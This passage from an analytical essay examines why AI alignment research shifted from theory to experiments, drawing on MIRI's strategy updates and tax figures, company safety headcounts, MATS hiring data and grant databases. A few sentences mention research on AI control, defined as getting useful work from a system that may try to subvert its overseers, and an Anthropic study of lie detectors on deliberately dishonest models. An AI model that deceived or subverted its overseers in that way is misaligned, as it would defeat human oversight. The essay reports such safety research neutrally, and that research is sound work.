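If money was scarce, funders had to decide how to divide it, so grant criteria could again explain the shift to experiments. Cotra thought one advantage of experiments on large models was that funders and other researchers could more easily judge whether a paper was progress. Large models made experiments both more informative and easier to judge, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. Cotra was speaking for herself and wrote that Open Philanthropy was not seeking applications on the subject, though it published a call for deep-learning projects later that year.

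The new experiments might increase the demand for theory, but this would do little for agent foundations, because the theory would be about neural networks. Betley and colleagues, for example, call for a mature science of alignment that could predict when a change in training will cause misbehaviour.

If language models caused the shift, empirical work should have risen soon after capable models became available, regardless of who funded it. Company researchers had the models first, so they should have run experiments first, and outsiders should have followed once OpenAI began selling access in 2020. Doctoral students on university stipends and researchers with patient funders should have started using the models about as quickly as people living on short grants. Aschenbrenner's complaint suggests some delay, since he still saw a lot of theory more than two years after GPT-3 appeared. If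 empirical work rose only after funders began asking for it, the models alone would not explain the shift.

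## The case that theorists changed their minds

Theory could also have shrunk because theorists stopped believing in it. A theorist might give up because the work had stalled, because they expected powerful AI to arrive before the work could be useful, or because nobody would fund it. MIRI is the best case for telling these reasons apart because it was the largest theory group, it explained each change of direction in public, and its tax filings show how much money it had at the time.

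### MIRI's decisions and its accounts

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the figures from those filings. The table shows them in millions of dollars, beside MIRI's decisions. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed, a rough measure of its reserves.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 | |
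| 2016 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | Adds an agenda on machine learning |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 | Cuts back that agenda and starts new, unpublished research |
| 2018 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.9 | Explains the new research and its policy of secrecy |
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | Announces that the new research has largely failed |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 | Continues to scale back research |
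| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 | |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 | Turns to policy and communications |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | |

MIRI had the least money when it made the first of these changes. It began 2016 with enough for about 15 months. That August, MIRI (2016) announced that about half its research effort would go to a new agenda led by Jessica Taylor, while the rest would stay on agent foundations. Taylor's agenda was still theoretical. Her team would develop formal models and tools, but would assume that future AI resembled the machine learning systems of the time. MIRI also hoped the new agenda would draw more machine learning researchers into alignment.

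If funders influenced MIRI's research, they most likely did so at this point, because an organization short of money might well choose a subject with wider appeal. But MIRI had just received $300,000 from the biologist and entrepreneur Blake Borgeson, the second-largest donation in its history. Open Philanthropy added $500,000 soon afterwards for work on both agendas, although MIRI reported that outside reviewers had mostly been negative about its recent papers. Taylor's agenda also brought the work closer to the AI that funders expected without making the work much easier to measure, so if MIRI was trying to please anyone, it was responding to a criterion of relevance.

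MIRI cut back Taylor's machine learning agenda in 2017, its best fundraising year until then. According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), donors gave $5.85 million, more than two and a half times the 2016 total, and about 42% of it came in cryptocurrency. The staff had found the agenda "less obviously tractable" than their other work, and the researchers on it had moved to other projects.

By then MIRI had chosen new directions. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, one reason was that staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, somewhat sooner than before. This was partly because AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, had beaten the best human Go players without any great conceptual advance. MIRI was then planning to spend only about $2.25 million that year, so the windfall does not explain the choice, though it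 paid for the growth that followed.

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, outlined the new research. He and his colleagues wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, that people could understand from the start, and they wrote software to test their intuitions about it. He called the aim "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was logical induction, an earlier MIRI result on how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He admitted that it was of no practical use to machine learning researchers, but he valued it because nobody could have written down any such theory a few years earlier.

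The new work involved a lot of programming, but it differed from the empirical work that later dominated the field because MIRI was not concentrating on trained neural networks. Soares thought it had a practical advantage because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, while agent foundations needed a rare kind of mathematician. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) sets a goal of hiring about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers. By the end of 2019 MIRI had added eight, and a ninth was about to start. This fits Cotra's view that good theorists are much scarcer than good engineers.

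MIRI also decided to keep most of its results secret. Soares worried that some insights might help others build more capable AI, and he found that researchers thought more freely when they knew nobody outside would see their ideas. He expected secrecy to make fundraising harder, since donors would struggle to judge research they couldn't see. He wrote that the policy had become workable partly because funding was less of a bottleneck than it used to be.

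Hardly any research is more difficult for funders to evaluate than secret research, yet donors kept paying for MIRI's. MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 donors in its winter 2018 fundraiser, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million (MIRI 2018). In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone, a grant that a strict measurability requirement would have ruled out. But MIRI's funders knew it well, and an unknown applicant who promised two years of secret research would probably have fared worse.

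### The verdict of 2020

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He and Yudkowsky had lost too much hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because progress was too slow given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares's judgment therefore depended on his timeline as well as the results, and someone who expected AGI in a hundred years might have found the same progress acceptable.

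He did not mention a shortage of money. At the end of 2020, MIRI had enough money to operate for about 17 months, not much more than before the 2016 change. But it thought its support was strong enough to skip the winter fundraiser, and it preferred to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors.

Less than five months later, MIRI had far more money than ever before. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports gifts worth $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. MIRI could spend only $2.5 million a year of the larger gift until 2025. Even without the money it could not yet spend, it ended 2021 with enough to operate for about three years.

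MIRI's total spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.3 million in 2022. If money had been holding its research back, MIRI should have expanded it. MIRI (2024) explained that it had begun to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and had not needed to raise more money because its research ambitions were smaller. This is the strongest evidence in the accounts that a theory group could shrink its research without a funder forcing it to.

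However, agent foundations was separate from the programme that failed. MIRI had run the two side by side and was still publishing theory in 2020. Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to describe an agent without fixing in advance where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, but MIRI did not try to enlarge it.

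MIRI's leaders also did not take up the experiments that were becoming popular elsewhere. They remained pessimistic about most other groups' proposals and thought their own next plans were unlikely to resemble them. MIRI often sent applicants who didn't suit its own research to Redwood Research, one of the newer empirical groups. But MIRI's change of mind explains why the field lost some theorists much better than it explains why the field gained so many experimenters.

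### From research to politics

In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive, announced the last change. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought the field very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, which made a political campaign look less hopeless.

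Soares and Yudkowsky also gave up because they believed that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make humans smarter. On that view, a patient funder or a few more years would not have made the theoretical work succeed, because the theorists were not intelligent enough.

MIRI had enough money for more than three years at the start of 2023, when it began to change course. The main sign of trouble is its revenue that year, which was only $1.9 million against $6.9 million in spending. But MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, so the low revenue is little evidence of what donors would have given if asked. A sceptic could still suspect that the leaders saw their old donors drifting away and moved to a cause with better prospects. At the end of 2024, however, MIRI still did not know how many funders of its alignment research would also fund its political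 work, and it thought the new strategy might be either easier or harder to fund.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the December 2025 campaign, the first in six years, raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fell well short of the $6 million target, but soon afterwards an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. The gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. They came more than two years after MIRI changed its strategy, so they are poor evidence of why it did so.

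### Researchers who changed direction

Paul Christiano has moved between theory and experiments in both directions. In a 2016 essay he argued that alignment research should focus on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built from large neural networks without new ideas about how intelligence works. He later led OpenAI's experiments with summaries, then founded the Alignment Research Center to work on theory. After some time away, he returned to the center in 2026 as its executive director.

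Like MIRI's leaders, Christiano thinks time is short, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects people to have months or years, not decades, to find a replacement amid great chaos, so he believes somebody should do the thinking beforehand. He gives the centre only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He still considers its work worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the danger and the centre may learn within a year if its approach is wrong.

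Yet Christiano also thinks that in 2016 he gave too little weight to the scientific understanding of AI systems. Although he returned to theory himself, he now believes that such understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work. If everyone in the field shared his opinions, only a small share of them would work on theory, even with unlimited funding.

In a note to Bourgon's announcement, Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, objected to the turn towards politics. She thought MIRI could contribute more through research in the longer run, and she wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. Her main argument was that scientific advisers to governments, regulators and decision makers at AI companies would find technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more convincing than philosophical ones. She also wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop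 theoretical frameworks for regulation. Grantmakers are not the only outsiders who ask for legible results, so a researcher who wants to influence a regulator has a reason to run experiments even if her salary is secure.

Other researchers stayed with theory and disputed the conclusions its critics drew from MIRI. One of them, probably Kosoy, commented under Wentworth's essay that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. The commenter argued that MIRI's extreme pessimism also discouraged people more subtly, because if MIRI was right, humanity was doomed whatever anyone did, so they might as well assume it was wrong and work on something else. The commenter, whom MIRI had supported in the past, credited it with solid contributions but accused it of living in an echo chamber, paying too little attention to earlier research and being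 badly organized. On this account, MIRI's failure was partly its own fault and is therefore weaker evidence against theory in general.

If the commenter is right, MIRI's change of mind could have influenced people well beyond its staff. Students would have avoided agent foundations, and funders could have treated MIRI's verdict as expert advice. Many of them may have misread it, since the research Soares called a failure was the newer programme. But the commenter had a stake in rescuing theory's reputation and gave no example of anyone put off by MIRI's announcement.

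A reader of Bourgon's announcement made the related objection that theorists' lack of success was weak evidence that alignment was too hard, since perhaps only ten to 20 people had ever developed an original approach and many of them thought alike. The reader added that conceptual progress can be invisible for years and then arrive suddenly, as it did with Darwin and Einstein. The argument has some merit, but supporters of any unproductive theory could use it indefinitely, and it gives a funder no way to identify the theorists who will eventually succeed.

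### The argument of June 2026

By 2026 some people in AI safety thought that work on the original problem, aligning superintelligence, had almost vanished. *PSA*, a LessWrong post from June, said that almost nobody was working on it directly. Its two writers had met someone who assumed that much of the safety community was. They listed the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. Most others, they wrote, tested what AI systems could do, studied misbehaviour, worked on policy or tried to make current models behave. They did not say that this was a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment. They later called their original title needlessly provocative.

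The longest reply is probably by Christiano. It praises the Alignment Research Center, and a similarly written comment in the same discussion quotes his 2016 essay as the commenter's own. The reply's writer estimates that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including research on supervising AI systems, on honesty and on what goes on inside models. The writer agrees that "incremental improvements" have received much more investment than methods meant to work however capable AI becomes. The writer attributes this partly to a growing interest in aligning systems only slightly more capable than people, then "building the plane as we fly it", and partly to the belief that researchers will find misalignment easier to correct once they have good examples to study.

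Both reasons concern what is likely to work, not whether an outsider can check the results, so they would lead a funder to apply a relevance criterion. But the same reply says that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists "are predictably underrating" foundational work. Since effective altruists have supplied much of the field's money, this could be partly a complaint about funders, although the reply doesn't say why the work is underrated.

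Another participant thought theory was in a slump because nobody could see how it fitted with large language models. Five years earlier, this person wrote, people had assumed that AGI would require deep insights into intelligence, which would also show how to control it. Developers then got very far with data, computing power and trial and error. Christiano answered that many theorists had long believed neural networks might be enough, and that his centre's methods were meant for such systems. His answer holds for his centre but not for MIRI, whose largest programme from 2017 to 2020 was an attempt to replace gradient descent.

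A critic of the post complained that it seemed to disqualify anyone who had contact with a current model. Much of the disagreement was about definitions, and the field could contain four small groups or several hundred people depending on what counted. Neither figure shows how the field had changed, because nobody in the discussion made the same count for an earlier year.

### People who left no account

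None of these researchers wrote that they had changed direction for lack of funding. Soares and Thiergart drew salaries from an organization with millions in reserve, and Christiano said he was passing up many other options to lead his centre. Someone who lost a six-month grant and became a programmer has less reason to explain the change in public, and fewer people would read the explanation. One commenter under Wentworth's essay described burning out while working alone on theory without funding, but such accounts are rare. Their rarity may mean that few people left for that reason, or only that those who did haven't said so publicly.

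People can also be wrong about their own motives. "There isn't enough time" is a more comfortable reason for leaving a subject than "I was getting nowhere", and both are more comfortable than "I followed the money". MIRI's 2020 assessment deserves more trust than most, because in it MIRI told donors that research they had funded had largely failed. MIRI would have been much less likely to tell them that it had chosen a subject to attract their money, so its silence about this is only weak evidence that it hadn't.

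A sincere report that theory had stalled does not rule out funding as the cause, because research with few people and short grants is more likely to stall. MIRI's experience is some evidence against that explanation. The organisation more than tripled its spending between 2017 and 2020, hired most of the staff it wanted, and still gave up on its main programme. But it spent the money on people who largely shared one view of the problem, and nobody knows what a dozen independent groups would have done with the same amount.

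## The case that AI companies hired the field

A researcher who left theory without explaining why may have taken a company job rather than lost a grant. The large AI companies can offer permanent jobs, high pay and plenty of computing power, whereas a researcher on short grants may have to reapply every few months. If the companies mostly wanted people who could run experiments, students would have learned to run experiments whatever grantmakers thought of theory. On this view, salaries set the direction of the field, and grants mainly helped people qualify for the jobs.

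### Two counts of company researchers

The figure that best supports this view is Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 people, most of them in companies' post-training teams. These teams take a network that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Arb Research's estimates for eight theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people, though some researchers may be counted twice. It has no estimate for general work on agent foundations, so the true number of theorists is probably somewhat higher, but the post-training teams are still several times larger.

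Arb Research rightly qualifies its figure with the words "in some sense". The training that keeps a chatbot from insulting customers also makes it worth paying for, so a company would need many of these employees even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence. An engineer who joins such a team hasn't necessarily chosen experiments over theory as a way to align AI.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses a narrower definition. It counts people who work full-time on technical AI safety at 67 active organizations, and classifies each organization under one type of work. Technical AI safety is a somewhat wider field than alignment.

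| Employer | People in 2025 | Main type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | Interpretability |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | Mixed, mostly experiments |
| OpenAI | 15 | Safety of language models |
| Meta | 5 | Safety of language models |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | Testing models |
| METR | 31 | Testing models |
| Dovetail, Alignment Research Center, CORAL and Orthogonal | 12 in all | Theory |
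| All others | 421 | Mixed |

The four big companies employ 90 of these 604 people, or about 15%, and the four theory groups employ 2%. These figures exclude MIRI's ten researchers because the analysis treats its technical work as having ended in 2024.

The company figures are probably too low. The analyst made "an intuitive guess" after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more, and another was surprised by how small the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were. The analyst conceded that the figures could leave out many employees who work on safety only some of the time. But even a large correction would leave a small group. Arb Research puts the safety team at less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies it compares. The columnist Parmy Olson guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts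 Don't* (2026) that the safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The same analysis estimates that the whole technical field grew from about 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025, after slow growth before 2020. It can't show when the companies hired, because it gives each organization its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year DeepMind began. But about 470 of the 604 people work at organizations that started in 2021 or later, and only 45 of those 470 work at Anthropic or Meta. Most of the visible growth therefore took place outside the big companies, which weakens the case that they hired the field. They could still have set its direction if people elsewhere were preparing for company jobs or copying company research.

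### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Improving human feedback accounted for 39% of them and interpretability for 24%. Only two papers, or 3%, concerned "safety by design", the category that includes formal proofs of how a system will behave. The categories describe a paper's subject rather than its method, so a theoretical paper on debate would fall under human feedback. The 3% is therefore not an estimate of theory's share, but it suggests that the companies published little work meant to guarantee safety in advance.

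The companies had commercial reasons for this pattern. Delaney and colleagues consider the incentives of a good reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful. A proof about an idealized agent has no similar benefit for a product. A company could therefore neglect agent foundations without caring whether outsiders can measure the field's progress. Its preference is closer to a relevance criterion, because it wants research that applies to the models it sells.

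Delaney and colleagues expected companies to remain uninterested in safety by design, interactions between AI systems, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can test remedies on it. The forecast about model organisms now looks wrong. In 2025 Arb Research listed an Anthropic study that tested lie detectors on deliberately dishonest models. Anthropic also had a team working on control, which means getting useful work from an AI system that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on that subject. The companies' interests had widened, but the new subjects were also experimental.

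Universities published more safety papers than companies did. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 255 company papers and 438 academic papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, after adjusting for joint authorship. The company papers were concentrated in alignment and testing. But such counts miss a lot of work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's posts, but a reader pointed out that it had overlooked a separate website where Anthropic publishes alignment research. Companies also keep some safety work secret because competitors could use it to improve their own models.

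### Training for the jobs that exist

The best evidence on what employers want comes from MATS, which has to place its graduates. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) summarizes 31 anonymous interviews with researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others. It sorts researchers into types that include Iterators, who are strong experimenters that work quickly and learn from each result, and Connectors, who are conceptual thinkers that link theory to experiments. Christiano is listed as an example of a Connector. Even Connectors can usually design and run an experiment, and there is no separate type for pure theorists.

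Safety teams at the big companies most wanted experienced Iterators. They had a long backlog of experiments to run and needed programmers good enough to work in an enormous codebase. Few organizations wanted more Connectors, though many MATS applicants hoped to become one. Small nonprofits usually exist to pursue one founder's idea, so they have little use for a second person with ideas. Universities valued Connectors somewhat more, but they also wanted Iterators most.

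Employers also find Iterators easier to recognize than Connectors. yams and colleagues suggest comparing two postdocs by their number of papers or code contributions, or two programmers by how fast they reach the same test score. Several experts may need to talk with someone over weeks to identify a promising Connector. A busy hiring manager therefore faces much the same difficulty as a busy grantmaker, and a finished experiment can impress both. A young theorist who wants a salary has a reason to build a portfolio of experiments even if she never plans to apply for a grant.

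Much of the preparation happens in programmes like MATS, where fellows work for 12 weeks with a mentor, often one from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, which a theorist would hardly need. *Where do MATS alumni go?* puts a recent intake at about 120 fellows, ten times as many people as the four theory groups have. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that employers trusted a recommendation from someone they knew more than publications or credentials. A fellowship is one of the few ways for an outsider to earn such a recommendation, so a newcomer who wants a company job has good reason to work on the kind of problem a company mentor studies.

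According to MATS, 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 alumni work at employers that include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and METR. That total includes nonprofits and a government body, so it doesn't show how many fellows the companies hired. Not all alumni went into experiments, or even into safety. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes one person working on "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI and two working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities.

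In the 2025 interviews, most technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable hires within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experiments. This is only an expectation, since MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up. If it proves right, changes in the job market could revive conceptual work without any change in grant criteria.

### Payroll and grants

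Companies don't report what they spend on safety researchers, so comparing that spending with grants requires assuming a cost per person. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, excluding computing, the 90 people in the narrower count would have cost $45 million in 2025, and the 500 in the broader one $250 million. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year. To match that, the companies would have had to spend about $1.7 million on each of the 90 people, or $300,000 on each of the 500.

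Companies therefore probably outspent the largest philanthropic funder if post-training counts as alignment research, and probably didn't if only dedicated safety teams count. The wider definition also overstates the companies' role in moving the field away from theory. Companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products, and MATS found that they fill those product jobs largely with engineers they already employ. Many of the 500 may never have belonged to the alignment field, so hiring them would not have taken anyone away from theory.

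The comparison is weaker for earlier years. On the narrower count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 85 safety researchers in 2022, who would have cost about $43 million at the same rate. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume the teams had already reached their 2025 size. The FTX Future Fund alone gave tens of millions of dollars to AI safety that year.

Theory groups had small budgets compared with either philanthropic or company funding. MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, enough to pay for about 15 company researchers at the assumed rate. A company could draw people away from theory without outspending all philanthropists, by making a better offer to a few dozen people or to the students who might have replaced them.

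### Where the explanation runs into trouble

Companies did little of this hiring before 2020. One reader of the headcount analysis, who was in the field in 2015, guessed that at most 30 people worldwide were working on catastrophic risks from AI at the time. The companies' small teams still had a large influence on experiments, since DeepMind produced the grid puzzles and OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human preferences. But there were too few company jobs to explain why MIRI changed its research in 2017, or why so few people had taken up theory by then.

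The companies have employed theorists as well as experimenters. Google DeepMind's safety teams include the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an AI system has reason to do. Anthropic employs the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose work on AI risk is mostly conceptual. However, neither example involves the kind of agent foundations research that MIRI pursued.

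Philanthropists also helped supply AI companies with researchers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI when donations and grants funded it, and now leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both support MATS, which trains people whom the companies may later hire. A funder could speed the move to experiments this way without rejecting any theorists.

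The 2024 interviews suggest that funders and employers wanted similar work. Funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants. But they would prefer more proposals in established directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals, to "a profusion of speculative new agendas". A student who learned to run experiments was therefore preparing for both a job and a grant, so her choice is weak evidence of which she wanted.

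People who never needed a grant are more informative about whether jobs drove the shift. If jobs did, newcomers should have turned to the subjects companies were recruiting for as vacancies opened. Doctoral students on university stipends should have moved from proofs to experiments as company openings multiplied, even if they never contacted a funder. Tenured professors who did not want to leave their universities should have moved much less, although they could use the same language models. Job advertisements would be a rough guide to company hiring at best, since a single listing can lead to ten hires or none, as the research group Epoch AI notes.

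## Did theory lose money? What the grant databases show

Unlike company salaries, grants leave a public record. Several people have used it to measure AI safety funding, but most wanted to know who gave the money and how much there was. Only one sorted the grants into theory and experiments. Finding out whether theorists lost money requires combining that count with funders' totals and individual awards, and small decisions about what to include can change the result severalfold.

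### The count of October 2024

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 post about Open Philanthropy, is the count that includes a category for theory. The analyst downloaded the funder's list of grants, kept those in the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and excluded the policy grants. The analyst then assigned each remaining grant a subject, usually from its title alone, and grouped the subjects into clusters called Empirical, Theory, Forecasting & Evaluating, Fieldbuilding and Other. The analysis took a few hours, and the analyst warns that it certainly contains errors.

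The analyst found $28 million in technical grants so far in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do, received 68% of that, mostly because of one call for proposals on language model benchmarks. Grants for other technical work totaled $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023. The analyst projected $10.8 million for all of 2024, 83% less than in 2022.

The post's written findings don't include an amount for theory, but they imply an upper limit. If 68% of $28 million paid for evaluations, about $9 million was left for all other technical subjects, which scales from ten months to the projected $10.8 million for twelve. Theory's share in 2024 was therefore at most 32%, and probably much lower, because the same $9 million also paid for interpretability, robustness, forecasting and the training of new researchers.

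The 83% fall is poor evidence that theory did worse than experiments, because the shrinking part of the budget also included most experimental work on alignment. Redwood Research, which runs experiments, received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023. If the analyst counted those grants in full, that drop accounts for more than a quarter of the first year's decline. The growing part of the budget was also empirical, since evaluations are experiments on trained models. The analyst instead complained that Open Philanthropy spent too much on measuring AI systems and training people, and too little on research that would make the systems safe. The post counts theory, interpretability and control as that kind of research.

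Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave another reason for low spending. He agreed with a critic that his team had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity" for a year or two, because it struggled to hire people who could judge technical work. The team had also looked for missed opportunities and found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. The staff shortage would have held back all grants, though it may have hurt most in subjects nobody on the team knew well.

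### One funder, several totals

The October count was also too low because it left out grants that Open Philanthropy had made but not yet published. A member of the technical safety team later put its 2024 grants at $40 million, so spending fell less that year than the post suggested. The same person expected more than $140 million in grants in 2025, over three times the 2024 total.

Other totals for the same funder are much larger. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds up the publicly listed grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, which also pay for policy and for work on other catastrophic risks. The table shows the totals in millions of dollars.

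| What the total covers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published technical grants in the October count | 28 (part of the year) | |
| Grants by the technical safety team | 40 | More than 140 |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 |
| Published grants by two of its funds | | 409 |

These figures cover different work, so they don't contradict one another, but they produce very different shares. A $2 million grant to a theorist in 2025 would have been about 1.4% of the technical team's money, or 0.5% of the published total. Comparing theory's share of the technical grants in 2022 with its share of the published total in 2025 would show a steep decline even if neither share had changed.

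The public lists are still incomplete. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* names three grants that Coefficient Giving had announced by September 2026 but not listed: $160 million for a research group called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they come to more than $240 million, about as much as the 75 grants for 2026 that the funder's main AI fund had listed by November combined.

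Sources disagree on whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grants rose or fell between 2023 and 2024. One compilation of its announcements shows a 43% fall, from $42.3 million to $24 million, while the chart on SFF's own website shows a 24% rise, from $33 million to $41 million. The most likely reason is that the two assign some grants to different years. Anyone trying to detect a change in theory funding between those years would have to resolve this discrepancy first.

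### MIRI, OpenAI and the total for 2017

MIRI's grants are easier to follow than most because Open Philanthropy described them at length and MIRI published its accounts. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. By one count, Open Philanthropy spent $43.2 million on technical AI safety in 2017, so MIRI received about 9% of it.

However, $30 million of the $43.2 million was the grant to OpenAI. Without it, the total is $13.2 million and MIRI's share rises from 9% to 28%. Both figures are defensible. The OpenAI grant came from the same funder under the same heading, but it was general support for an organization that built AI as well as studying its safety, and nobody can tell from the grant how much of it paid for alignment research. The choice matters because 2017 is the natural starting point for measuring a decline, and theory will appear to have lost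 a much larger share of funding if the starting figure is 28% rather than 9%.

Both percentages understate theory's share because they leave out theoretical work done outside MIRI. In 2016, Open Philanthropy also began funding the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, with $5.6 million, and some of CHAI's research was theoretical.

A grant's date can mislead as much as its label. The usual method counts a grant in full in the year of the award, although the recipient may spend it over several years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a second award of $2,652,500 over two years, starting in February 2019 and including money added that November. It also lists a third, of $7,703,750, in 2020. The table below, in millions of dollars, compares the usual method with one that spreads each award evenly over its term,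 on the assumption that the 2020 award covered 2020 and 2021.

| Year | Counted at award | Spread over the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.75 | 0.31 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2019 | 2.65 | 2.47 |
| 2020 | 7.70 | 6.12 |
| 2021 | 0 | 3.96 |

Both columns add up to $14.1 million. In the first, which counts grants at award, MIRI's Open Philanthropy funding falls to zero in 2018 and again in 2021. In the second, it quadruples between 2017 and 2018, keeps growing until 2020, and then falls by about a third. The second column is much closer to what MIRI's staff would have experienced. Counted at award, the 2017 grant exceeds MIRI's total spending that year, though Open Philanthropy meant it to cover only about half the annual budget.

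Spreading the grants is still only an approximation. MIRI reported receiving $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, less than either column shows, so the funder must have paid on some other schedule. Anyone who spreads MIRI's grants also has to spread all the others before calculating a share. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, attributes the swings in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals partly to large multi-year grants, such as the five-year, $11 million grant to CHAI in 2021. This may be why analysts disagree about when the funder's technical spending peaked. The October 2024 count puts the peak in 2022, and another compilation puts it in 2021, at $81.7 million.

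Private gifts are even more erratic. The same overview includes $20 million in cryptocurrency donations that MIRI received in 2021. By the usual method, 2021 was theory's best-funded year up to that point, although MIRI was already cutting back its research.

### Two larger databases

A dataset posted on LessWrong in 2026 covers many more funders. It lists $763.6 million in grants up to the middle of that year, including $176.8 million from Open Philanthropy, $159 million from the UK AI Security Institute and $144 million from SFF. Field-building received $326.1 million (43%) and evaluations received $96.7 million (13%). The dataset has a category for agent foundations but none for theory as a whole.

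The dataset is much too coarse to fill that gap. It has only 79 entries for all funders and years, while SFF made 88 grants in 2025 alone, so it must group many SFF grants together, including those to MIRI and Wentworth. Some of the other entries are budgets that governments announced for whole programmes, such as Britain's £100 million and Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars. A share calculated from these entries would mix grants that theorists had received with money that governments had only promised.

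The dataset's figure for interpretability is too low. It records about $1 million in grants for the subject, but *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists a $2.6 million interpretability grant that Open Philanthropy made to the research group EleutherAI in November 2023, and there were other interpretability awards in 2022. The dataset must have either omitted the missing grants or put them under another heading. Interpretability is a popular subject with a distinctive name, so its grants should be easier to track than grants for theory. If the dataset missed most of the interpretability money, its figure for agent foundations deserves little trust.

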